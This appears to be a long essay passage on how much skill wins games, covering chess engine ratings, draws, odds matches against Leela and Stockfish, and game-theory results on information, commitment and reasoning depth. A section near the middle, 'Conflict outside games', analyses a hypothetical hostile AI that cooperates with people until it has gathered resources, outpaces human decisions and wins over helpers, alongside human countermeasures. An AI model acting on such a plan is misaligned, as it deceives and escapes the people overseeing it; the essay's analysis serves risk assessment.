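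The likely cause is that both sides in these games lose pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many different games pass through the same few late positions. The largest Oware networks evaluated those positions better than smaller networks did, but evaluated openings worse. During training, the largest network first improved at openings and then lost some of that improvement. This hurt its play overall because the opening often decides the game, while even a simple search can find the right move near the end. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in checkers, where the shift towards late positions is harder to see.

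A rating that stops rising does not by itself show that better play has stopped winning more games. A comparison with a perfect player showed that this had happened in Connect Four, but in Oware the rating stopped rising because the training had failed.

### What longer thinking buys in chess

A chess program can also improve by looking further ahead. Programmers measure this in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, the program Stockfish 9 played matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper.

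| Depth of the shallower search | Rating gain from one more ply |
|---|---|
| 8 | 254 |
| 12 | 124 |
| 16 | 66 |
| 20 | 29 |
| 24 | 28 |

Searching an extra ply helps only if it leads the program to a better move, and a program that already searches 20 plies has usually found a good one. Each extra ply also takes more computation than the last, because there are more positions to examine.

Doubling the thinking time is a fairer test because it accounts for the extra time that stronger play takes. When Stockfish 9 had 15 seconds for 40 moves, doubling its time added 109 rating points. The gain was 83 points at one minute and 46 at five minutes. It was still 45 at 20 minutes, but that figure comes from only 100 games and could easily be off by 20 points either way. The gain from each doubling of thinking time in chess therefore shrank long before play was perfect, whereas in Hex each doubling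 of training added about 150 points all the way up to perfect play.

rebel13.nl nevertheless found the gains at long time limits surprisingly large. Twenty years earlier, many people had expected programs that searched 14 plies to draw nearly all their games.

### When most games end in draws

Draws do become more common as programs improve and take longer over their moves. These figures, which rebel13.nl collected, go up to about 2018.

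| Games between programs | Draws |
|---|---|
| All ratings, fast games | 29% |
| Rated 3000 or more, fast games | 48% |
| Rated 3400 or more, fast games | 67% |
| Rated 3400 or more, ten times as much time | 85% |
| Five finals of the TCEC engine championship | 89% |

The last two rows cover only a few hundred games each, but the trend is clear. More recently, Schröder (*Diary STC rating list*) tested the 11 January 2026 version of Stockfish in 27,000 fast games against other strong programs, and 62% were draws.

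Draws limit how large an advantage a player can have. If 89% of games are certain to be drawn, a player who wins all the others averages only 0.555 per game, which corresponds to a rating lead of 38 points.

But the draw rate also depends on how closely the players are matched. In very fast games against a copy of itself, Stockfish 9 drew 55% of games when it had twice as much time as the copy and 34% when it had eight times as much. A high draw rate may therefore mean only that two players are about equally good at a game in which small mistakes seldom lose, and it doesn't prove that a much better player would also draw.

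The stronger player's measured advantage also depends on how draws are scored. In Schröder's test, Stockfish won 8,937 games and lost 1,358, and its average score was 0.64 with each draw counted as half a point. If the players had replayed every draw until one of them won, with the same chances each time, Stockfish would have won 87% of the contests.

### Chess ratings and the intelligence explosion

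Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. He showed on the Princeton CITP blog that the best programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computers had become exponentially faster and the programs' methods had improved at a similar rate. He argued that machine design might follow the same pattern. If a machine's rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, raising its intelligence from 10 units to a million would make it improve only six times as fast.

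Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo ratings is exponential growth in strength. Ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, which multiplies strength by 1.33 each year and by ten every eight years. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that the two scales give identical predictions, but noted that a change of scale can turn any straight line into an exponential curve. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI. The United States Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. One reader replied that any number is arbitrary because we know only which player is better. Felten accepted that this was "arguably correct for chess".

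The choice of scale makes no difference to what a player wins. With the Connect Four exponent of 0.55, a player with 10% more computing than an otherwise equal rival has an expected score of 0.513, whether the rival has a thousand units or a million. The extra 10% is 100 units in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Felten is right that each further unit of computing helps less, but a 10% lead over a rival helps as much as before. If budgets grow while the prize stays the same, the next 10% will eventually cost more than it adds to expected winnings, but it may not if the prize grows with the budgets.

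### Has chess reached its ceiling?

Felten thought that the growth in chess ratings would soon end on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. He explained this with a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves. If a game lasts 50 moves, she makes one mistake every two games on average, so Felten assumed that she plays half her games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent she breaks even in those games and, at worst, loses all the others. She therefore scores at least 25%, and her rating is at most about 200 points below perfection. (If her mistakes are independent, she plays 61% of her games without one, and the gap is at most about 150 points.)

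Ken Regan's research on programs' error rates suggested that a perfect player would be rated about 3600. Stockfish was then at about 3400 and AlphaZero perhaps at 3500, so Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years.

They have slowed down but not stopped. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish at three speeds of play.

| Version | Fast games | Medium games | Slow games |
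|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9, February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 |
| Stockfish 12, September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| Stockfish 15, April 2022 | 3461 | 3605 | 3599 |
| Stockfish 18, January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

In slow games, Stockfish gained 133 points in less than three years and then took more than five years to gain another 135. Extra time also helps it less than it used to. Stockfish 9 was rated 314 points higher in slow games than in fast ones, and Stockfish 18 only 112 points higher. One would expect both trends from a program approaching perfect play.

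Yet the total gain in slow games, 268 points, is more than the 200 that Felten thought programs could still gain. The ceiling may be higher than Regan estimated, or the programs may have started further below it on the modest desktop computer used for these tests. The ratings can't show which is true, because each list has its own zero point. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess gives Stockfish 19 a rating of 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines are far too strong for their ratings to correspond to human ones.

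The latest versions of the chess engine Stockfish are still clearly better than the ones before. Its developers report that version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. Version 18 had gained up to 46 points over version 17.

### Why rating differences don't simply add up

On the Computer Chess Index, however, Stockfish 18 is only 10 to 31 points above Stockfish 17. Different test conditions may explain this, but so may a weakness in the Elo system, which assumes that a lead over one opponent carries over to others when it sometimes doesn't.

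Elo ratings assume that players have a consistent ranking and that the leads between them add up, as Anna's 200 points over Boris and his 200 over Clara added up to 400. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when the right order is obvious.

Suppose Anna wins 55% of her games against Boris and 55% against Clara, while Boris wins 95% of his against Clara. Anna is the best of the three, since she beats both of the others more often than not. But if each plays the other two equally often, Boris wins 70% of his games and Anna only 55%. The ratings that best fit these results put Boris about 77 rating points above Anna and predict that she will win 39% of their games, when she actually wins 55%.

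Bertrand and colleagues solve this problem by giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The first player's chance of winning is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v₁v₂(u₁ − u₂)))

A player with high consistency nearly always beats weaker players and nearly always loses to stronger ones. Anna has low consistency, because her results are much the same whoever she plays. If everyone has the same consistency, the formula reduces to Elo.

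Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in a large collection of games between programs, and on average their method predicted those results better than Elo did. They also analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of the war video game StarCraft. Among chess players who had met more than 80 times, a single ranking by strength fitted the results. The StarCraft results fitted such a ranking less well, even among players who had met more than 200 times.

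This is a reason to be careful with very large rating leads, which people usually calculate by adding up many small ones. If each of ten successive versions of a program beats the one before it, the last may still do better or worse against the first than the sum suggests. Neumann and Gros checked their Connect Four results for a similar problem. They recalculated the ratings without games between their own programs, using only games that involved a perfect solver or deliberately weakened versions of it. The exponent for network size hardly changed.

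### Luck among players of nearly equal skill

When rivals become equally good, luck decides more of their results, even if the amount of luck in each game stays the same. Chess involves luck even though it has no dice, because one program may happen to get a position that it misjudges while its opponent does not.

Suppose several programs each play 100 games against opponents of average strength, and 60% of the games end in draws. Luck alone then typically moves a program's total up or down by about 3.2 points. The table shows how much of the variation in the totals comes from luck, depending on how much the programs differ in skill.

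| Typical difference from the average rating | Effect of skill on 100 games | Share of the variation due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 5% |
| 20 | 2.9 points | 55% |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 95% |

(The shares compare the squares of the two effects, because that is how independent sources of variation combine.)

The best chess programs can be very close in strength. CCRL (2025), a group that tests chess engines, rated the top three at 4090, 4081 and 4077 in a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. The margin of error for the first two was ten points either way, so even after more than 4,000 games each, CCRL could not be sure which was stronger. If the first really is 13 points stronger than the third, and 60% of their games are drawn, it would win a 100-game match only about seven times in ten.

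Luck can make one of two equal players look stronger even in a very long test. rebel13.nl simulated matches between identical players, with wins, draws and losses equally likely, and found that one of them could score 51.1% over 5,000 games. A programmer who got that result after changing a program would probably keep the change, although it might have made the program slightly worse. The scores took about 100,000 games to settle reliably within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. Real programs draw more often, so they would need somewhat fewer games.

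Further improvement is still as valuable, because an extra rating point raises a player's expected score most against an equal opponent. But it is hard to tell from a few results whether the player has really improved.

### Distance from perfect play

Between evenly matched rivals, stronger play can keep winning more games as long as both are still some way from perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest programs already make almost no mistakes, so they have little room to improve. Checkers is solved too, and ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Researchers have also essentially solved heads-up limit poker, a two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes. An opponent can win almost nothing against the solution in the long run, though anyone with good cards can beat it over a single evening.

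Where no perfect player exists, researchers can still estimate indirectly how far a program is from perfect play. If a program beats a copy of itself by thinking for twice as long, it was not playing perfectly before. By this test, Stockfish 9 still had room to improve even with 20 minutes for 40 moves. If the extra time made no difference, that would be weaker evidence that the program played perfectly, because both copies might share a blind spot. A commenter on Felten's post, a master of correspondence chess, suggested using positions with seven pieces or fewer, for which databases list the perfect moves. Researchers could switch off the programs' access to the databases and count how often they chose a worse move. This would measure their endgame play well, but they could still be making many undetected mistakes in the opening and middle game.

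A small change in the rules can put perfect play much further away. Jones's programs learned almost perfect Hex on a nine-by-nine board in about three hours on a single graphics card. If each extra row and column continued to multiply that time by seven, an eleven-by-eleven board would take about six days and a nineteen-by-nineteen board nearly 100,000 years. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the seven small boards on which the trend was measured. But if it is even roughly right, two rivals would run out of improvements on the nine-by-nine board in an afternoon, but could keep doubling their computing for decades on the nineteen-by-nineteen board and still find mistakes to exploit.

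## How much material disadvantage skill can overcome

When a program wins almost every game, the score shows only that it is much stronger. Chess players have long made such games close by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts without a piece or two. The handicap at which both sides score equally shows how much missing material a lead in skill can make up for.

### An amateur against Stockfish

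In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes looking for the material handicap at which he could beat Stockfish 14. He put his rating at about 1100 and the program's at 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula would give him about one chance in 1.3 million.

| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | Lost only one |
| Two bishops | 4 | Won two, lost two |
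| Rook | About 50 | First draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more |
| Knight | A few | Lost badly every time |

He tried to avoid terrible mistakes and trade pieces whenever he could. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. When he had an extra queen, he started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. If both sides traded off all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 points to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to trap him with. An extra rook helped him less because rooks start in the corners and do little until late in the game. By the time he could use it, Stockfish had usually won most of the material back.

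Two bishops therefore made up for a deficit of nearly 2,450 rating points, although four games are far too few to measure this precisely.

titotal used the result against a comparison by Robert Miles, who had likened people fighting a very capable AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. An amateur can beat a grandmaster, titotal replied, if he has an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have far more resources than it did, and some imbalance will always be too large for any intelligence to overcome. He added that a less intelligent AI that cooperated with people might then defeat a more intelligent one that didn't.

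He did not claim to know how large the imbalance would have to be. He thought having 30% more people would certainly not be enough, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. But the imbalance could be enormous if the AI still depended on people for electricity while all the world's armies were against it.

### A piece has no fixed price in rating points

An extra piece makes up for a larger rating gap when the weaker player is more skilled, because it takes some skill to turn extra resources into a win. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has given many students knight odds, meaning he starts the game without one of his knights. Kaufman estimated that the knight was worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player was an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 when the weaker player was rated 1800, and perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds.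 Children lose pieces by accident so often that one more or less hardly matters.

Experiments with programs do not show the same pattern. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (2022), Hintze had Stockfish 11 play against itself at 20 search depths and with 21 different sets of missing pieces. Missing a piece lowered the ratings of the shallowest searches more than those of the deeper ones, perhaps partly because the deeper searches drew more games. But even the shallowest version played at about 1600, so the experiment did not test play with as many blunders as a child's. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and converting its results into ratings took several rounds of curve fitting.

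### Playing for the guaranteed result or for mistakes

Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong program for titotal's experiment. It chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, and its developers have tuned it for games with equal pieces. That assumption is sensible against an equal, because it leads Stockfish to aim for the result a player can guarantee under the minimax theorem, but without a queen Stockfish can guarantee only a loss.

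Suppose a program that is far behind against an amateur can either retreat quietly or set a trap. If it retreats, it wins 5% of the time. If it sets the trap, it wins if the amateur misses the one good reply, which happens 30% of the time, and otherwise loses at once. The trap is the better choice, but a program that assumes the amateur will find that reply will retreat. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by picking traps that an amateur would fall into.

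As in matching pennies, a player who exploits an opponent's weaknesses gives up the guaranteed result. But a player who is a queen behind has little to lose by doing so.

Developers of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero have built versions designed to play at a material disadvantage. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They then trained Leela on games at knight odds against a program that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows that the trained version avoids trades, even when that means retreating to a worse square, and aims for pawn formations that people have seldom played.

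Two matches at knight odds show roughly what this training added. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the version that had only contempt, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won one game, lost six and drew seven against the specially trained version. By the Elo formula, Leela improved by about 280 rating points, or about 430 counting only the fastest games. With so few games, either figure could be off by a lot.

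Learning to play against fallible opponents would more than make up for the extra handicap of giving up a rook instead of a knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost to the trained bots 14 to 2 when they started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when they started without a rook. The larger handicap lowered Leela's performance by only about 210 rating points, although Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the 14 rook games.

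The same idea also changes how much Leela gains from searching longer. Ordinarily, the longer it searches, the better the replies it predicts from its opponent. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a method that limits how carefully the program works out the opponent's replies while it keeps searching more deeply for its own moves. Joshi tested this method and ordinary search at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

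| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, opponent kept fallible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary method, searching 25 times as many positions made the program win less often, because it rejected traps that a perfect opponent would see through. With Joshi's method, the extra search helped a lot. He reports that the method added about 150 rating points to the bots' results against people online.

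Some of the bots' strength may not depend on specifically human weaknesses. Kaufman argues that a side with less material should avoid trades against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. titotal gives the same reason for trading when ahead. In the developers' tests, giving odds to a person rated 2500 was about as hard as giving them to a humanlike program of the same strength. The bots probably profit from mistakes that most imperfect players make.

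People can also learn the bots' habits. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, with a blitz rating of about 2470 on the chess site Lichess, lost the first couple of games at queen odds, slowly worked out how to play, and had scored over 50% after about 70 games. The post suggests that Leela could adapt too, by studying each opponent's past games instead of relying on a model of the average player.

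### What more time is worth

Leela normally moves within a second or two, whatever the time limit, so a slower game mostly helps the person. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, rated 2473, played eight games at knight odds, with an hour for each game and 30 seconds added per move. Benjamin won two, lost one and drew five, according to a report by Kaufman that Blass (2025) quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Kaufman also reports that a day later Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost by 8.5 to 0.5 at the same odds, in nine games with three minutes each and two seconds added per move.

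A larger test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook and its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The opponents played in person for prize money, so they had little opportunity to cheat and a reason to try hard.

| Leela's results at rook odds | Average rating of opponents | Wins, draws, losses | Leela's performance rating |
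|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz against grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Slow games in Jerusalem | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

Leela's performance rating, the rating at which a player would expect to get the score it got, was almost 600 points lower in the slow games. Without a rook, it could beat the best blitz players in the world, but the operator estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would score evenly against it in slow games.

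The 600-point gap is uncertain. The figures come from the operator, who ran the bots on his home computers, although anyone can look up the games on Lichess. The two groups of opponents were also very different. In Jerusalem, 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. If the whole group was 100 points stronger than its ratings, Leela's performance rating was about 2420 and the gap shrinks to about 490. Leela also played at blitz speed against up to 12 people at once, so the result does not show what would happen if both sides had 90 minutes.

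Every winner in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure of how closely a player's moves match a strong program's. Some players lost with accuracies of 90–92%. This suggests that even a large advantage requires careful play, but accuracy is partly a measure of the result itself, because anyone who keeps an extra rook to the end has made few costly mistakes.

Small amounts of extra time can matter as well. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight and Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of 30 games. Strong players did so badly with three minutes per game that he allowed them an extra second per move. Leela's performance rating then fell by over 100 points, though many of the players had also had practice by then. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average,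 so the extra second added over a minute to a three-minute game. Even so, only Jeffery Xiong, an exceptionally strong blitz player, won the prize, by 20 points to 14.

Stockfish, playing without a queen, won one of ten games against titotal, who guessed his own rating at 1100. That result corresponds to a rating of about 720 for Stockfish. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a person needs to be close to international master strength to score evenly in blitz against Leela when it starts without its queen. If that means about 2300, Leela did almost 1,600 points better than Stockfish. Even if faster play explains 600 of those points, Leela, which was built to trouble weaker opponents, would still be about 1,000 points stronger. This comparison is rough because it rests on ten games and a guessed rating, but it makes titotal's wins with an extra queen poor evidence of what a well-prepared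 opponent could do.

His more general point still holds. A side with more resources can sometimes do well by leaving a cleverer opponent little to think about. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela within about ten attempts when Leela started without its knights and bishops. An amateur who joined the discussion of Kaufman's report drew five of 14 blitz games at rook odds, as many as Nakamura had. In several of them, he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth until the game was a draw.

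### Conflict outside games

Unlike chess, real conflicts involve things like secrets, new technology and betrayal, which titotal expects to favour the more intelligent side. Most of these can also help the side with more resources.

Unlike a chess player, a clever side in a real conflict can bluff and hide its preparations, though missing information also limits its own calculations. Leela's developers could also draw on over a million games the bots had played by December 2025. An AI in its first serious conflict with people could read about past wars, but it couldn't lose a few thousand wars to learn what mistakes its opponents make.

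In war, a side that invents a new weapon may make its opponent's larger army useless. Chess players can't invent new pieces, which is a strong reason to expect intelligence to count for more in war than in chess. On the other hand, a government that is losing to a cleverer company can change the law or withdraw the company's licence, whereas a losing chess player can't change the rules.

Leela's opponents also have to play without help. Kaufman excluded anyone he suspected of using a chess program from his prize, with good reason, since an ordinary program with an extra queen would almost certainly beat Leela. A country facing a cleverer opponent could get help, though the opponent might win over its helpers.

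In odds chess, both players know when the game begins and which pieces are missing. An AI that planned to act against people could cooperate with them until it had gathered enough resources, and so might never have to start a conflict at a material disadvantage. titotal's scenario excludes this possibility by assuming that people discover the AI early. People can also act before any conflict by limiting how much money, equipment and authority an AI system controls.

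Finally, chess players take turns, but a fast AI would not have to wait for people to reply. It might take a thousand steps before a committee could meet. The AI would then have the extra time that helped the players in Jerusalem. People could recover some of that time by building delays into important decisions, as a bank does when it holds a large transfer for a day so someone can check it.

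## When thinking further ahead than the opponent does not help

Extra time to think helped the people who played Leela in Jerusalem. In other contests, a player can do worse because rivals know what she knows, or because she reasons several steps further than everyone else. Neither disadvantage arises when someone is solving a problem posed by nature.

### Free information about nature

Suppose the farmer's risky crop still earns $100 in a dry season and nothing in a wet one, but the safe crop now earns $40. If the chance of a dry season is 50%, the risky crop is better, earning $50 on average. Now a neighbour offers a free forecast that is right 80% of the time. When it predicts a dry season, the farmer plants the risky crop and earns $80 on average. When it predicts a wet one, the farmer plants the safe crop and earns $40. The forecast raises the farmer's average earnings to $60. If it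 were worthless, the farmer could ignore it and still earn $50 on average.

The same reasoning applies to any decision that one person makes alone:

E[max_a E(u | s)] ≥ max_a E(u)

Here a is the action, u is the payoff and s is what the person learns. The left side is the average payoff when the person chooses the best action after learning s, and the right side is the average payoff of the best action chosen without learning s. The left side can't be smaller, because the person can take the same action whatever s is. The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when one source of information is better than another for every decision maker. I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, published a proof in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected payoff of the best choice.

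The proof assumes that whether the farmer hears the forecast has no effect on whether it rains, but an opponent may behave differently on learning that a player is well informed.

Suppose Anna wants to sell Boris an old car that is equally likely to be sound or ruined. A sound car is worth $10,000 to her and $12,000 to him, and a ruined one is worth nothing to either. If neither can tell which it is, they can agree on a price of $5,500, and each gains $500 on average. The table shows what happens if a mechanic gives Anna a free report on the car.

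| Situation | Anna's average result |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a report | $5,500 |
| Anna has read a report, and Boris doesn't know | $7,750 |
| Anna has read a report, and Boris knows she has | $5,000 |
| Anna can show Boris the report | $5,500 |

If she reads the report secretly, she keeps a sound car and sells a ruined one for $5,500. But if Boris knows she has read it, he realises that she would accept $5,500 only for a ruined car, so he refuses to buy and she loses her $500 gain. She can recover the gain by showing him the report and selling a sound car for, say, $11,000. The information hurts her only when he knows she has it and she can't prove what she learned.

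### The driver who cannot swerve

Being able to reconsider can also be a disadvantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses. The table lists Anna's payoff first, in dollars.

| | Boris swerves | Boris drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Anna swerves | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Anna drives on | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If both drivers can reconsider until the last moment and neither has an advantage, each can drive on with a probability of 10%. Neither could then gain by changing their own probability, and each loses $1 on average.

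Now suppose Anna locks her steering wheel while Boris watches. He would lose $10 by swerving and $100 by crashing, so he swerves and she wins $10. Being clever doesn't help him, since Anna is relying on him to notice the lock and work out what it means. If she could see that he was wearing a blindfold, she would have no reason to lock the wheel.

The economist Thomas Schelling applied this idea to bargaining and nuclear threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator who can't make concessions may get a better deal than one who can, if the other side knows about this constraint. An intelligent negotiator could create the constraint deliberately. Anna, for example, could sign a public contract to give away $95 if she swerves. Swerving would then cost her $105, which is worse than crashing. But if both drivers commit at the same moment, they crash.

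Commitment doesn't help in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. A chess player who announced her next ten moves would only help her opponent. Commitment does help in Chicken, where both drivers want to avoid a crash, because the first to commit to driving straight leaves the other to swerve.

### One step ahead of the crowd

Suppose 100 people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and answers 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that way answers 22.2. Economists call these steps *levels of reasoning*, and the answer at level k is 50 × (2/3)^k.

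| Level | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 9.9 |
| Without limit | 0 |

When the winner is whoever answers closest to two-thirds of the average, zero is the equilibrium answer, because if everyone chooses it, nobody can do better by choosing another number. But suppose 98 people answer 33, one answers 22 and one answers 0. The average is 32.6, so the target is 21.7 and the person who answered 22 wins. The person who answered 0 is further from the target than the 98 who reasoned only one step.

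Investors can face a similar problem, as Ho, Camerer and Weigelt pointed out in 1998. Suppose a share rises by $1 a day until most investors sell, and then falls back to its original price. If most of them will sell on day 30, it is best to sell on day 29 and make $29. An investor who expects everyone to try to sell a day before everyone else, and repeats this reasoning back to the first day, sells immediately and makes nothing.

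The person who answered 0 did the mathematics correctly but overestimated the other people, just as Leela's ordinary search overestimated its opponent at queen odds.

### Would evolution favour deeper thinkers?

If thinking ahead helps on average, natural selection should favour it. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) tested this idea in a model where a large population repeatedly plays the same two-player game. "Dumb" players are born with one move and always make it. Smart-1 players know how common each kind of dumb player is and choose a move that could be a good reply. Smart-2 players can also predict the smart-1 players, and so on. Each type becomes more common if it earns more than average.

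Suppose only one move is left after ruling out every move that a reasoning player would never make. Dumb players born with any other move die out. The surviving dumb players and all the smart players end up making the right move, and from then on they earn the same. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". Whenever the population settles into a stable pattern of play, some dumb players remain, as do smart players of every level.

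If thinking uses resources, smart players can do worse than dumb players who have the right move. Suppose thinkers use 1% of their food to maintain a larger brain, and everyone's number of children is proportional to the food left over. After 100 generations, the ratio of thinkers to dumb players with the right move falls to 37% of what it was. Stahl found that if each higher level of reasoning uses more resources, there is a limit to how smart a surviving type can be. Mohlin (2009) found that when players use levels of reasoning in unfamiliar games, several fairly unsophisticated types survive together under plausible assumptions.

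Stahl answered the objection that life involves more than one game by saying that a dumb player could be born with a separate move for each. With ten games and three moves in each, there would be 3^10, or 59,049, kinds of dumb player, and the kind with the right move in every game would do as well as a thinker. He conceded that this might not work with infinitely many games, but he doubted that the smartest players would win even then.

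Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, found that players who learn what others want have a clear advantage, even if this ability has a small drawback. In the simplest version of their model, Anna chooses left or right, and Boris then chooses between the two outcomes on that side. Suppose the left side offers her 10 or 0, and the right side offers her 6 or 4. She should go left if Boris prefers the outcome that gives her 10, and right if he prefers the one that gives her 0. If she knows nothing about his preferences, any fixed rule will be wrong about half the time.

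She can learn Boris's preferences by watching him choose. New outcomes keep arriving, and each game assigns one of the available outcomes to each of its four end points. With 100 outcomes, there are 100 million possible games but only 4,950 pairs of different outcomes to compare. One more outcome adds about 4 million games but only 100 pairs. If people play 100,000 games before the next outcome arrives, each new pair comes up roughly 20 times. A player who remembers Boris's choices can therefore predict what he will do in games that nobody has played before, while a player who has to learn each game separately will have seen very few of the possible games.

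The advantage of learning opponents' preferences depends on how fast new outcomes arrive. Robalino and Robson show that players who learn these preferences and respond to them correctly take over the population if, as the number of outcomes N grows, the number of games played between arrivals grows faster than N but more slowly than N³. If new outcomes arrive faster, nobody can learn the preferences in time. If they arrive more slowly, players who only remember past games have already seen nearly every game, and even a small fitness penalty for learning preferences could put the players who learn them behind.

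The two models give different results mainly because of this supply of new games. In Stahl's model, the game stays the same, so a player can inherit the right move, whereas in Robalino and Robson's, no inherited rule is right for all the games still to come. Their players also benefit from a particular kind of intelligence, the ability to learn what other people want and use that knowledge in a new situation.

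Robalino and Robson illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. A monkey on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys run away. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may have made the call by accident once and repeated it because it worked. It escapes the fight either way, but it could work out how to use the others' fear in a different situation only if it understands that fear.

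### What happens when people play the guessing game

The models leave out how quickly real people learn. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a 60-question test of completing visual patterns. They divided each session into higher and lower scorers and put the students in groups of three. Each group played ten rounds of a game in which the guess closest to 70% of the group's average won $6. The students knew whether each member of their group was a higher or lower scorer, and saw everyone's guesses after each round.

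In the first round, higher scorers chose 42.9 on average and lower scorers 43.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average target was therefore about 30, so 0 would usually have been a poor choice. Over all ten rounds, higher scorers in mixed groups earned $3.56 more than lower scorers (about $21.80 against $18.20). The gap grew from 27 cents a round in the first half to 44 cents in the second.

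In mixed groups, the higher scorers' average choice was only 0.4 below that of the lower scorers, so they must have won by being better at choosing the right number at the right time. Gill and Prowse estimated that about 60% of the higher scorers moved up a level of reasoning during the game, compared with 28% of the lower scorers. The higher scorers also reasoned at a higher level when more of their opponents were high scorers, averaging 1.97 in groups made up only of higher scorers and 1.76 in mixed groups. The lower scorers showed no clear adjustment to their opponents.

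More thinking would have helped most of these students. Even the higher scorers generally fell short of the most profitable level of thinking, which would have earned them about $4.60 more. But groups of three higher scorers earned exactly as much on average as groups of lower scorers, because each group shared the same $6 a round. This was true even though all three members chose 0 in 29% of the last two rounds in the higher-scoring groups, compared with 13% in the lower-scoring ones.

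### When intelligent partners help each other

Intelligence can raise everyone's earnings if the players have something to gain from cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players is better off defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) separated people into groups by intelligence and had them play such games repeatedly. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, and when a game ended the players got new partners.

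At first, the more intelligent groups cooperated about as often as the less intelligent ones. Their cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the others stayed at about 40%. Less intelligent players defected more often after a round in which both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 units immediately but risked losing them 23 in each later round. Proto and colleagues compare this with "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to apply it.

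When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one session, so the more intelligent players were not simply kinder. We can explain the low cooperation by calculating whether a player does better by always defecting or by cooperating until the partner defects.

| Chance of another round | Gain from cooperating with a partner who does the same | Loss from cooperating with a partner who always defects |
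|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67 | 13 |
| 50% | 21 | 13 |

Starting with cooperation carries the same risk in both games, but the possible reward is three times as large in the longer one. Intelligence also made little difference to cooperation in games where nobody could gain from breaking an agreement.

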